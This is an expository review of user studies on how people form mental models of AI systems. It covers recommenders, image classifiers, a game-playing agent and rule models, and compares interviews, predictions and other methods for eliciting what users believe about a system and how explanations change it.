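The proposal measures what an explanation Y adds to an explanation X as H(Y) − I(X;Y), where H(Y) is the amount of intelligible information in Y and I(X;Y) is the amount they share. Some overlap is desirable because it helps readers connect the two explanations. Like the first explanation, the second has gaps. The researchers have not yet tested the idea on users, and they suggest only rough ways to estimate H, such as using the explanation's length.

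Users also generalise from the outputs they see. One of the office workers noticed that the screen did not change after she talked with her manager in the office, and wrongly concluded that the software did not use sound.

First impressions of a system can matter more than later ones. In *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (2022), which extends a 2021 conference paper about the same experiment, Nourani, Roy and colleagues gave students a tool that searched 30 cooking videos for actions, objects and places. The students used it to check whether kitchen staff were following rules, such as a limit on how many days a week they could use pineapple. The tool was good at recognising some things, such as carrots, and bad at others, such as pineapple. Four of the rules exposed its strengths and four its weaknesses. About half of the 110 students in the analysis started with the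 rules that exposed its strengths, and the rest with the others. Within each group, about half also saw explanations, which marked the relevant parts of a video and listed what the tool had detected there.

Although all the students had worked through the same rules by the end, those who started with the tool's strengths made more mistakes about whether staff were following the rules than those who started with its weaknesses, apparently because they trusted the tool too much. The students who started with its weaknesses underestimated how well it recognised the things it was good at. The two groups' estimates for the things it was bad at did not differ significantly. The order had a modest effect, accounting for about 6% of the variation in each measure.

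The explanations did not remove these effects. The students correctly predicted whether the tool would match a query to particular images about 60% of the time, with or without explanations, compared with about 50% for guessing. The explanations did make them more confident.

It is hard to say which order is better for users, since the group that understood the tool's strengths more accurately did worse at the task. Neither order taught students much about the tool's weaknesses. Nourani and colleagues suspect this was because missed detections were hard to notice, as students had to look through the videos the tool had listed as not matching to find one. Students answered the questions straight after the task, so the experiment cannot show how long a first impression lasts.

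### Explaining surprises away

The office study followed people for longer. Tullio and colleagues interviewed eight staff members once before the screens went up and four times afterwards, about once a week. They asked what the software sensed, which inputs mattered most, and how it turned them into a colour. In one of the two buildings, the screens also showed up to three of the inputs behind the current estimate, with phrases like "talking detected".

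Over the weeks, staff dropped many of their mistaken beliefs about the inputs. They named about two correct inputs in both the first and last weeks, but they named fewer inputs in total in the last week, so a larger share were correct. Their reasons were not always good; one participant correctly ruled out cameras, but only because they seemed "too Big Brother".

The participants' beliefs about how the software used its inputs hardly changed. Two thought it followed a simple set of rules. Two thought it worked out the manager's activity and looked up its importance. Three thought it compared the manager's current activity with past patterns, which was closest to the truth. The eighth believed throughout that the manager set the colour by hand. When the interviewer asked why the screen might be red while the manager was free, this participant suggested that the manager had finished her work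 but "hadn't hit the key". This participant's screen also showed the inputs behind each estimate, but the participant thought they were there to justify the manager's choice.

Beliefs about inputs may be easier to correct because a single observation can count against them. A screen that stays green through a loud conversation, for example, is evidence that the software does not listen. But someone who thinks the software follows rules can explain almost any colour by adding another rule. One participant explained a flickering screen by deciding that the software had a "confused" state.

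The extra information on some screens did not help much. It listed inputs but did not describe how the software combined them, so people had little reason to rethink the process. Staff who learned of a new input from the screen one week had usually stopped mentioning it by the next. Two of the three people with the most accurate accounts had screens without this information.

The study had only eight participants, too few to show how common such persistence is. The researchers also asked much the same questions every week, and some participants may have repeated their earlier answers to be consistent. Several said at the end that they had little confidence in their accounts, and they may have kept them only because they had nothing better.

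### Teaching people how a system works

If people rarely revise their idea of how a system works, it may help to teach them before they form one. Kulesza and colleagues tried this in 2012 with their internet radio station. All 62 participants had a 15-minute tutorial on how to use it, and 30 of them had another 15 minutes on how it worked. Those 30 learned, for instance, that the station measured how similar two artists were by comparing the words people used to describe them. Everyone then used the station for five days on their own.

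The researchers tested participants' understanding at the start and end with six multiple-choice questions, such as what to do to hear more artists like the Beatles. Each answer added or subtracted 1 to 4 points, depending on whether it was right and how many options the participant had felt able to rule out. The group given 15 minutes of extra teaching scored higher both times. Neither group's average changed significantly over the five days, although the group without the extra teaching became more confident that they understood the system.

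It is less clear whether the teaching gave people better control. Only listeners can judge whether a playlist suits them, so the researchers asked participants how satisfied they were and whether adjusting the station was worth the effort. The extra teaching did not make people significantly more satisfied, and their final scores did not predict satisfaction either. People whose scores improved more over the five days were more likely to find the effort worthwhile, but the improvement explained only 7% of the variation in their answers.

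Kulesza and colleagues think that improving an already sound mental model helped people control the station. Causation could also run the other way, because people who enjoy adjusting a station may learn more about it as they go. The researchers doubt this, because people who made more adjustments improved more only in the group with the extra teaching (a correlation of 0.39, against 0.01 in the other group). But with about 30 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

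Rismani and colleagues measured control more directly, by logging what people did with the writing assistant. They expected participants who watched the longer video, which explained how the assistant worked, to steer it more actively. They found no significant difference in how often the two groups asked for suggestions, accepted them, edited them or wrote instructions. The two groups also wrote a similar share of their letters themselves. Those who watched the longer video tended to write somewhat more detailed instructions, but only in a handful of cases.

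The interviews suggest why knowing more made so little difference. Participants said they accepted a suggestion when it sounded like something they would write or connected well with their sentence, and they could judge that without knowing how the assistant worked. They felt in control because they could ask for suggestions when they wanted and reject or edit them. However, the researchers chose a sample size to detect a large effect, so the experiment could easily have missed smaller differences in behaviour.

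The researchers rated both groups' letters about equally for relevance, flow and tone. The letters differed in grammatical errors, probably because participants who had watched the longer video accepted more suggestions with planted mistakes, relative to the length of their letters, according to the logs. This analysis was exploratory, and the share of accepted suggestions that contained a mistake was not significantly higher in that group (p = 0.08). The researchers' outline of the longer video includes nothing about how often the suggestions contain mistakes, which would have been more useful for catching them.

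## Asking users why a system gave a particular output

The most direct way to find out what someone believes about a system is to show them one input and its output and ask why the system gave that output. The researcher then compares the answer with what the output depended on. The question is easy to understand, and people can answer it without technical vocabulary. However, they can give the right reason without knowing much about the system, because they may be repeating an explanation they have just read or naming what would be a sensible basis for the decision.

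The comparison also assumes that the researcher knows what the output depended on. With a learned system, the researcher can find out by changing part of the input and seeing whether the output changes. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with models that estimated age from hand X-rays. They trained some models on data in which every X-ray from the pre-puberty group carried a hospital's tag. Then they added the tag to X-rays that a model had put in other age groups. They counted the model as relying on the tag if it now put more than 85% of these X-rays in the pre-puberty group. They counted a model as normal if the tag and their other planted signals each moved fewer than 10% of the X-rays.

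Even when researchers know the exact rule, it can be unclear which reasons are correct. Suppose the lender in the earlier example approves someone with a high income, a clean record and a guarantor. The guarantor is enough for approval, and so are the income and the record together, so removing any one of the three wouldn't change the decision. If a reason is correct only when removing it would change the decision, none of the three is correct, yet "she had a guarantor" is surely a reasonable answer. Researchers can leave such cases out, or decide in advance which answers to accept.

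### Ways of asking

Researchers can ask users why a system gave an output before they see an explanation, afterwards, or both. Answers given beforehand show what people expect and what they have worked out from the outputs. Asking again afterwards shows how each person's answer changed, but by then people have also seen the same cases twice, and some may take the repeated question as a hint that their first answer was wrong. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) criticises an earlier experiment for always showing images first without explanations and then with them, because people learn from the first round. Using separate groups avoids this problem but requires more participants.

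Users can answer in their own words or choose from a list. Open answers can reveal beliefs the researchers hadn't thought of, such as the idea that a recommender uses the singer's tone of voice. A list makes people consider every feature on it, but it can also suggest ideas they didn't already have, and they can guess. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) combined the two methods. The researchers invented two kinds of block-shaped animal, Peeky and Stretchy, and trained a classifier to tell them apart. Participants marked each of five attributes, such as the animal's colour or the background, as relevant or irrelevant to the system, and justified each answer in a sentence.

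The written justifications showed that some correct answers came from faulty observations. One group saw counterfactual images, in which the researchers had gradually altered an animal until the classifier's output changed. The background was irrelevant, but its colour also shifted very slightly. Twenty-nine people said that the background did not change and correctly called it irrelevant. Another 21 noticed the shift, and 12 of them wrongly concluded that the background was relevant. From the answers alone, the participants who missed the shift would have looked better informed than those who noticed it.

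Researchers can also name an alternative in the question. If they ask why a classifier labelled a photograph "wolf", a user might mention pointed ears and thick fur, which huskies also have. Asking "Why wolf and not husky?" prompts the user to name a difference between the two. Similarly, if the lender refuses an applicant with a high income, a blemished credit record and no guarantor, users asked "Why?" may mention only the credit record. Asking what would have led to approval gives them more reason to mention the missing guarantor.

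Questions about what a system does not use seem harder. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked people to list features that an image classifier ignored. So many misinterpreted the question that the researchers left these answers out of their analysis.

### The classifier that relied on snow

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the attribution method LIME. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

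The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. The classifier got eight right, but it called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The researchers asked whether the students trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then showed the same photographs with LIME explanations, which left visible only the parts that had counted most towards the answer, and asked the same questions again.

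| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Three evaluators read each answer, and the majority decided whether it mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent as a feature the classifier might be using. Before seeing the explanations, even the students who named snow also speculated about other patterns, but afterwards they were much more certain about the snow.

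Students' trust in the classifier did not always match their understanding of it. At the end, only two students failed to name snow but three still trusted the classifier, so at least one trusted it despite having noticed the snow. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, people also judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Asking users whether they trust a system therefore cannot replace asking them why it gave a particular output.

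The experiment shows that students could understand the explanations. It is weaker evidence that they needed them, because no group looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Twelve students had already thought of the snow or background, presumably helped by the two mistakes and by knowing that classifiers often pick up on backgrounds. Some of the others might have thought of it on a second look. Naming snow is also little different from describing the explanation, since a picture showing only the snow practically gives the answer.

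### Asking after every song

Kulesza and colleagues asked their 17 participants, who still had the explanation sheets in front of them, why the system had recommended each song. Each participant received one of four versions of the sheets, which differed in soundness and completeness. Five people received the medium version, and each of the other three versions went to four people.

| Soundness | Completeness | What "Why this Song" described | Similar listeners shown | Flow chart of the whole process | System's confidence |
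|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | a sample of the 100 trees | 15 | yes | yes |
| medium | medium | one tree imitating the 100 | 10 | no | yes |
| high | low | a sample of the 100 trees | 5 | no | no |
| low | high | one tree with a single feature | 15 | yes | yes |

The researchers counted a statement as correct if the participant named a song feature the recommender used, said a combination of features was responsible, or said the artist came from listeners with similar tastes. They counted it as incorrect if the participant named a feature the recommender did not use or described the process wrongly. Each participant's score was the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10. The score also included answers to a final questionnaire.

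The highest score was 8.4. People whose sheets were both the most sound and the most complete took three of the top four places. This surprised the researchers, who had expected so much information to overwhelm participants. Completeness seemed to matter more than soundness. The two groups with highly complete sheets named an average of 5.5 correct features and 4.6 incorrect ones per person, compared with 4.3 and 6.3 in the other groups. People whose sheets were highly sound but not very complete had some of the lowest scores. However, each version had only four or five people, so one talkative or unusually careful participant could change these results considerably.

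Like the participant who asked about lyrics, everyone at some point thought the recommender had information that it lacked. When the researchers asked whether the explanations included every important detail, the average answer was 13 on a scale from 0 ("never") to 21 ("always"). Participants who think an explanation leaves things out have a reason to fill the gaps themselves. The group with the most complete sheets gave an average answer of 18, and only one of its members said anything incorrect in the final questionnaire.

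The scores may partly reflect what was on the sheets, because repeating an explanation could raise or lower a score depending on how sound the explanation was. The more sound versions of "Why this Song" showed several features for each recommendation, and anyone who read one out could earn credit for a correct statement. The medium version described a single decision tree, but the real recommender combined 100 trees, so someone who accurately repeated that the computer had followed one path through a tree would have lost a point.

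One participant with the least sound explanation sheets could not understand why the explanation kept going back to loudness and never mentioned energy or anything else. The real recommender could use energy, so the participant had good reason to doubt the explanation.

### Which features people name

Alqaraawi and colleagues compared people who saw explanations with people who did not. Their 64 participants, all with a technical background, studied a neural network that detected objects in photographs. For each of 14 new photographs, they saw 12 similar examples with the network's results. The network had correctly found the animal in question, a cat or a horse, in six examples, missed it in three, and reported one that was not there in the other three. Half of the participants also saw a saliency map for every example, but nobody saw a map for the new photograph.

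Participants listed two or three features they believed the network was sensitive to, and then predicted whether it would recognise a cat or horse in the new photograph, so they were giving reasons for an output they had not yet seen. The researchers divided the features into ones a saliency map could highlight, such as ears, legs, fur or a saddle, and general attributes of the picture, such as its background, contrast or colour. With maps, 83.9% of the features people named were of the kind a map could highlight, compared with 54.6% without maps.

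The maps clearly changed what people said, but the experiment cannot show whether their answers became more accurate, because the researchers had no list of the features the network used. Contrast or brightness may well affect the network's output, but a map cannot show this because neither belongs to a particular spot in the picture. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that maps might lead people to neglect such attributes.

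The predictions provide a partial check. Participants who had seen maps predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% for the others, a barely statistically significant difference (p = 0.045). The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, correctly in six and wrongly in four, so both groups did worse than the 71% they would have scored by always predicting that it would report the animal. Participants predicted 79.4% of outputs correctly when the network was right, but only 46.9% when it reported an absent animal and 36.7% when it missed one that was there. Davis and colleagues cite this experiment to show how far people overestimate a system's accuracy.

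The reasons people gave changed a lot, but their predictions improved only slightly. This may be because people can know that ears matter without knowing how much they matter or whether the network will detect them from a new angle.

### Where a correct reason can come from

In all three experiments, people could have given a correct reason by repeating the explanation or by saying what would be sensible in the world. Most people asked why a classifier called an animal a wolf will mention the animal, and if the classifier works as intended, they will be right even if they have never seen the classifier before. Which reasons seem sensible depends on the person. A student of machine learning, for example, would fairly readily suspect that the classifier used the snow.

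*Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) describes a user study in which participants saw highlights on the words that had led a classifier to judge a review deceptive, with no explanation of why those words mattered. When participants could not make sense of the highlights, they either ignored them or made up reasons that had nothing to do with the model. The researchers then added descriptions, written by a language model, of broader patterns that the words might reflect. Participants considered these carefully but tended to accept the ones that matched their own ideas about fake reviews. When asked why a system gave a particular output, users may therefore repeat an explanation they accepted because it fit what they already believed.

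Variations on the wolves and huskies example show when a researcher can tell these sources apart. The table lists the reason each of three imaginary people would give for an output.

| Classifier uses | Explanation highlights | Person who repeats the explanation | Person who says what is sensible | Person who knows the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the animal | the animal | the animal | the animal | the animal |
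| snow | snow | snow | **the animal** | snow |
| the animal | snow | **snow** | the animal | the animal |
| snow | trees | **trees** | **the animal** | snow |

(Bold marks a wrong reason.)

Someone who understands a classifier, someone who relies on common sense and someone who repeats the explanation will all give the same answer if the classifier works properly and the explanation is accurate. Using a flawed classifier, as Ribeiro and colleagues did, reveals who relies on common sense, but not who repeats the explanation. Only a flawed classifier with a misleading explanation distinguishes all three. But a misleading explanation makes it harder to learn how the classifier works, so this combination mainly tests whether people check the explanation against the outputs.

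Explanations can also mislead unintentionally. Adebayo and colleagues found that attribution maps tended to highlight the hospital tag even for models that did not rely on it. A doctor who read such a map correctly could still be wrong in saying that the model used the tag.

### New cases and deliberately flawed systems

A practical way to detect repetition is to remove the explanation and ask about new cases. Colin and colleagues did this with photographs of wolves and huskies, using about 30 people for each type of explanation. Participants studied photographs with a biased classifier's answers and an explanation of each answer. They then predicted its answers for new photographs without seeing explanations, because explanations can give away the output. One comparison group never saw explanations. The researchers gave another group maps of whatever stood out to the eye, which contained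 no information about the classifier, to check whether any map would help by making people look harder.

By the last of three sessions, people who saw no explanations predicted 62.9% of the answers correctly, and people who saw the uninformative maps predicted 61.4%. Those who had studied maps from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions a network responded to, predicted 84.1%. All six attribution methods tested produced some improvement over the three sessions. These participants had learned something they could apply to new photographs, which supports the original experiment's conclusion that explanations can reveal this kind of flaw. In a harder task, where the classifier had misclassified half the photographs, none of the six methods did better overall than showing no explanation.

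*VisionLogic* (2025) reports a more recent version with 465 people across three tasks. In the task with wolves and huskies, people who saw no explanations scored 70.3% in the last session. Those who saw explanations from the paper's own method, which highlights visual features that the network's answer depends on, scored 91.0%. One of two older methods led to slightly lower scores than no explanation.

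As with the lender, the choice of test cases matters. Someone who thought the snow classifier looked at the animal would still have correctly predicted eight of the ten outputs in the original experiment, because that belief gives wrong predictions only for a husky in snow or a wolf on grass.

Deliberately flawed systems help with the problem of plausibility, provided that people don't expect the flaw. Sixt and colleagues used invented animals to try to ensure this, since nobody has prior beliefs about a Peeky. The real difference between the two animals was the position of their legs, but the researchers also made colour a clue when the legs were ambiguous. Among people who saw only a grid of images sorted by the classifier's answers, 86% recognised that the legs were relevant and 59% that colour was. The first figure is weaker evidence that they understood the classifier, because they had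 just learned to tell the animals apart themselves. The counterfactual images raised the figure for colour to 82%. A third group saw highlighted regions meant to represent concepts the network had learned, and answered only about 32% of all the questions correctly, although guessing would have given 50%. Some of them had expected only relevant features to be highlighted.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested whether people could tell which of two possible reasons mattered more to a network. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, so a network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. They then estimated how much each network relied on the caption by measuring its accuracy on pictures without captions. Fifty people looked at saliency maps and rated how important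 the picture and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important one only 52% of the time, and were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

Whether people notice a flaw also depends on whether they are looking for it. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend various dog-breed classifiers for use, on a scale from 1 to 5, and why. They warned half of the participants about signals that a model might wrongly rely on. Participants who were not warned did not clearly reject flawed models, giving them a median rating of 3 with each of three kinds of explanation and 4 with no explanation. Among those who were warned, the median was 2 with the kind of explanation that measured how much the model depended on a concept chosen in advance, such as a tag. The other medians were still 3 or 4. Ribeiro and colleagues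 gave no such warning, but they showed students of machine learning two conspicuous mistakes by an algorithm and then asked how it "is able to distinguish" two animals. That question may have had a similar effect.

Researchers can also ask for reasons and predictions together. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior? (2026)*, people predicted how a language model would answer a follow-up question, first without and then with the model's explanation of its earlier answer, and wrote down how they had decided. Some first predicted correctly using a simple rule of thumb, then switched to a wrong prediction because of a plausible detail in the explanation that had no bearing on the model's next answer. Researchers could tell from the predictions alone that the explanation had misled these people, but they needed the written reasons to tell which part of it was responsible.

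## Asking users to describe how the whole system works

Someone can know why a system gave one output without knowing what it will do with the next input. To find out what people believe about a system's general behaviour, researchers ask them to describe how it works. People can say in their own words which inputs matter, how the system combines them and when it goes wrong. But they may leave out things they know, and what they mention depends a good deal on how researchers ask.

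### A program that plays a strategy game

In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) had 124 people predict what a game-playing agent would do and then describe how it decided. None of the participants was majoring in computer science or had taken a course in AI. The agent controlled a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants. At each decision point it had to attack something, such as an enemy fort or a friendly city. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damaging friends. After destroying its target, the tank moved to a new map with its remaining health, and the task ended when the tank died.

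The agent had learned to play by reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system tries out actions and adjusts to the rewards they bring. Over 30,000 practice games, it learned to estimate how many points each possible attack would earn from then on, with later points counting for less. It made a separate estimate for each of six types of reward, such as the points for destroying an enemy fort or the penalty for damaging a friendly one. It then chose the attack with the highest total:

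Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here, s is the state of the game, a is a possible attack, c is a type of reward, and Q_c(s, a) is the agent's estimate for that type. The sum runs over all six types.

The researchers divided participants into four groups of about 30. One group saw only the game and the agent's moves. Another also saw reward bars, which showed the six estimates for every possible attack. A third group saw saliency maps instead. To make these, the researchers changed one property of one object at a time, for example by turning an enemy into a friend, and measured how much the agent's estimates changed. The last group saw both bars and maps.

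All four groups worked through the same 14 decisions. Each time, participants clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack and wrote why. They then saw what it did and, in three of the groups, an explanation. After the last decision, they answered a more general question: "Please describe the steps in the agent's approach or method."

The researchers looked for four ideas in the descriptions, each worth 25% of full marks:

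- The agent acts consistently.
- It tries to maximise its score.
- It attacks enemies rather than friends.
- It prefers targets that are large (12.5%) and healthy (12.5%).

Descriptions earned a little extra credit for subtler observations and lost marks for misconceptions. The researchers report using 18 codes to classify the descriptions, but the paper's appendix lists 25. Two researchers, one of whom had helped design the agent, independently coded a fifth of the descriptions and agreed 90.2% of the time. One of them then coded the rest.

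People who had seen both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than people who had seen neither (p = 0.005). The researchers also compared everyone who had seen reward bars with everyone who had not, and found a significant difference (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

Some of the advantage may come from people repeating the explanation. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent tried to maximise its score, 36 had seen the bars. The tutorial had introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, so anyone who remembered that was close to earning a quarter of the marks.

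Only eight people noticed that the agent overestimated the risk of harming its friends, but all eight had seen the bars. During training the agent had sometimes attacked at random, hitting friends as well as enemies, and its estimates still allowed for such accidents after the random attacks had stopped. There is weaker evidence that maps helped people notice something the bars did not. Ten of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die had seen maps, but half of all participants had seen them, so this could easily be chance.

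Descriptions also reflected what people already knew. In the group without explanations, people with at least ten hours' experience with strategy games tended to write better descriptions (a correlation of 0.44). In the group with both explanations, the correlation was slightly negative.

### Good descriptions and poor predictions

The group that had seen both explanations did not predict the agent's decisions best. At three of the 14 decisions, that group had the lowest accuracy and the group without explanations had the highest. Anderson and colleagues think people with both explanations had too much to take in. These participants had four times as many saliency maps as the group that saw only maps, and one of them called the task "confusing all around".

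The reasons people wrote down suggest another problem, which is that an idea can earn marks in a description and still lead to a wrong prediction. At one of these decisions, a participant who had seen both explanations predicted wrongly, partly because they thought the agent "attacks enemies with more HP" (health points). That idea earned marks in the descriptions, but this time the agent attacked the enemy with the least health. Someone who had seen no explanations predicted this correctly and gave the enemy's low health as the reason, although a preference for weak targets would have lost marks as a general description of the agent.

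A description usually states tendencies, which aren't enough to predict what a system will do when two of them conflict. The agent preferred healthy targets because they were worth more points, but other considerations could outweigh this. People would have had to estimate the totals to predict its choice, and hardly anyone could do that from a rule of thumb. At two decisions, the agent chose neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group predicted its choice better than the 25% expected from guessing.

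People also expected the agent to defend its friends. At one decision, an enemy tank was threatening a friendly city, and 77% of participants wrongly predicted what the agent would do. Many thought it would attack the tank, but it ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy on the map. Groups that had seen reward bars predicted such decisions better than the others, but still not well.

The researchers sorted participants' reasons for their predictions into six categories. The four main ones appear below, with the average number of times a participant used each one over the 14 decisions. Participants could give more than one reason for a prediction.

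| Reason | No explanation | Saliency maps | Reward bars | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current state of the game | 11.6 | 11.2 | 9.1 | 10.4 |
| Something the agent had done before | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| An earlier explanation | – | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| What the next explanation would show | – | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.3 |

The other two categories were rare: saying that the agent acted at random, and saying what the participant would do in its place.

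Most of the reasons participants gave referred to what was on the game map, such as a fort's size or health. People who had seen reward bars also often imagined what the bars would look like for the next decision. This is a sensible way to simulate the agent, which did choose by adding up the reward estimates shown in the bars, but it did not clearly improve their predictions. The categories of reasons also overlap, because the saliency maps showed size and health too. When someone mentioned a small fort with little health, the researchers could not tell whether that person was thinking of the game or of the saliency maps.

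The mismatch probably isn't due to people having seen more decisions by the time they described the system. They gave their descriptions after seeing all 14 decisions and made their early predictions with little information, but no group's predictions improved over the session.

### Describing one class of outputs

Researchers can also ask users the narrower question of what characterises the cases that a system puts in a particular class. In *Interpretable Decision Sets*, Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) asked people to write such descriptions from two kinds of rule model: decision sets, in which each rule applies independently of the others, and decision lists, in which the system checks the rules in order and applies the first one that fits.

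The lender's system from the earlier example could take either form. As a decision set, it has two rules for approval:

- Approve anyone with a guarantor.
- Approve anyone with a high income and a clean record.

As a decision list, it might read:

1. If the applicant has a guarantor, approve.
2. Otherwise, if the credit record is blemished, refuse.
3. Otherwise, if the income is high, approve.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

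Both versions give the same decisions. A reader can describe who gets a loan under the decision set by copying out its two rules. In the list, the third rule seems to make a high income enough, but it covers only people with clean records, because the second rule has already dealt with the others. Readers have to remember this, and longer lists give them more to remember.

Lakkaraju and colleagues found that people working from decision sets wrote more accurate descriptions than people working from decision lists, and did so in less time and with fewer words. A longer description therefore doesn't necessarily show better understanding, and may just mean that the writer had to work through more exceptions. The experiment also tested something different from the game study, because its participants described rules already written out, while participants in the game had to work out the agent's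 habits from its moves and from partial explanations.

### Interviews, drawings and other methods

A written answer at the end of a session is easy to collect, but it records only what people remembered to mention. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* reports that researchers typically study mental models of computer systems through structured interviews or by questioning people during another task. Hoffman and colleagues list 11 methods and give the strengths and weaknesses of most of them. Block and Ragan (2020), in *Micro-entries*, compare several methods by whether they record changes over time and whether they encourage people to reflect. Six ways of getting a description cover most of what researchers do.

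| Method | What people do | What it brings out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | Answer questions, usually after using the system | Beliefs about whatever the interviewer asks | Forgotten details, and how beliefs changed |
| Think-aloud | Say what they are thinking while using the system | Beliefs as they form | Thoughts at difficult moments, when people tend to fall silent |
| Teach-back | Explain the system as if teaching someone | How people connect what they know | Earlier beliefs they have since dropped |
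| Drawing | Sketch the system however they like | Images, comparisons and attitudes | Steps that people know but find hard to draw |
| Concept map | Draw labelled boxes and connect them | How people think the parts are related | Beliefs of people who have not practised the technique |
| Repeated short entries | Note and explain patterns during use | When a belief changed, and what prompted it | Ideas that a prompt interrupts |

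The same person can give quite different accounts under different methods. In *Exploring Mental Models for Transparent and Controllable Recommender Systems*, Ngo, Kunkel and Ziegler (2020) interviewed ten regular Netflix users for about an hour each. During the session, participants also thought aloud while looking for a comedy to watch that evening, and drew their image of Netflix. All ten thought of recommendation as a four-step process in which Netflix collects data about its users, infers a profile of each, compares users or films, and makes recommendations.

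The drawings often did not match what the same people had said. One participant described all four steps in the interview but drew Netflix as a house. Another drew a monster that held out films with its many tentacles. The researchers read this as a negative view of Netflix, and his complaint during the think-aloud task that the films on offer seemed completely random helps to explain it. Someone who saw only the drawings might conclude that neither participant had any idea of a process.

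The interview questions may have contributed to the agreement about the four steps. The interviewer asked which data the system used and what happened to the data to generate recommendations, so anyone who answered both questions described a process that starts with data and ends with recommendations. Ngo and colleagues also did not check the answers against Netflix's actual algorithm, so their study does not show how accurate participants' beliefs were. One participant thought that her recommendations depended partly on what her Facebook friends had watched. The researchers consider this belief unfounded but cite no evidence about what Netflix does.

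Interviewers can reduce this problem by asking more open questions, but people may then say very little. Hoffman and colleagues think some structure is necessary, because people may not be able to explain everything they understand, or explain it well. They suggest asking people to describe a system's main components or steps just after using it, and to imagine situations in which it might make mistakes.

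Researchers can also ask people to criticise an explanation. In the ShadowBox Lite method, participants read an explanation, for example of how a car's cruise control works, list what is right and wrong with it, and then compare their list with an expert's. This takes much less time than analysing a long interview, but it may not reveal the whole mental model, since people mostly respond to the explanation they are given.

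All these methods depend on what people can put into words or pictures. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) argues that records of how people play a game against or alongside an AI can also reveal their mental models, including parts they don't consciously report. But a move can have several explanations, so researchers may still need to ask players about it.

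### Finding out how the parts connect

Schrills and Franke (2020), in *How to Answer Why*, argue that the right method depends on the kind of mistake a researcher wants to find. A person can leave out something that matters, include something that doesn't, or connect the right things in the wrong way. In their example, an AI that diagnoses diabetes considers the time of day, because meals affect blood sugar. Someone who doesn't know that the AI considers the time of day has left out something that matters.

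A list of the inputs someone mentions can reveal the first two kinds of mistake but not the third. In the lender example, it would show that User A forgot about the credit record, but not that User B wrongly thinks applicants must meet all three conditions.

Asking people which things go together reveals some mistaken connections. Having them draw a diagram with arrows reveals more, because it also shows what they think influences what. But B and someone who knew the exact rule could both draw an arrow from each of the three inputs to the lender's decision. To distinguish them, the diagram would also have to show whether an applicant must meet all of the conditions or only some.

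Schrills and Franke propose asking people to build rules instead. Participants would look at patient profiles and diagnoses from a mock AI whose rules the researchers had written. They would then assemble rules from lists of options. For example, one rule might be that a diagnosis of diabetes becomes more likely if a patient is tired and has blood glucose above a certain level. Researchers could count the correct elements, the missing elements and the correct connections before and after an explanation.

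The proposal would probably work well for the lender, but Schrills and Franke had not yet tried it on anyone. It also requires people to express their beliefs as rules. Someone who thinks the AI compares each patient with similar patients from the past would have no way to say so. They would still have to build rules, and the researchers might credit them with a mental model they did not have.

### Following a description as it changes

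Descriptions collected at the end of a session reveal little about how people arrived at them. Participants can watch a recording of what they did and explain it, but they may have forgotten their earlier beliefs or may unintentionally make up reasons. Block and Ragan therefore suggest collecting short written entries while people use the system. At intervals, the software prompts them to describe a pattern they have noticed and how they would explain it. The software records the time of each entry and keeps the old version when someone revises it.

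In one invented example, a user explores an image classifier that can recognise tench, a kind of fish. After 14 minutes she wonders whether tench are people or fish, because the classifier responds to fingers and human faces as well as to fish. A minute later she decides that they are fish, but she still can't explain the fingers. After 20 minutes, she suspects that the photographs show people holding up fish they have caught. An interview at the end might have recorded this last idea without the confusion that led to it.

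The prompts can interrupt people while they are testing an idea, and people may feel obliged to explain a pattern they had not thought about. Participants with written notes also have less to remember, so they may come to understand a system differently from ordinary users. Block and Ragan had not compared their method with others, so it is unclear whether the extra detail is worth the interruptions.

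The weekly interviews in the study by Tullio and colleagues applied the same idea at longer intervals. Weekly interviews disturb people less, but they can miss a belief that someone forms and drops between two interviews.

### How researchers choose a method

Since every method misses something, Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one. They cite evidence that different methods can lead to the same conclusions, but also cases where the results differed. In one study, people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting it. In another, people could run a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. Analysing descriptions takes a lot of work, so they suggest that researchers collect them from a representative group of 10 to 12 participants. If participants who give better descriptions also perform better, later studies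 could measure performance alone.

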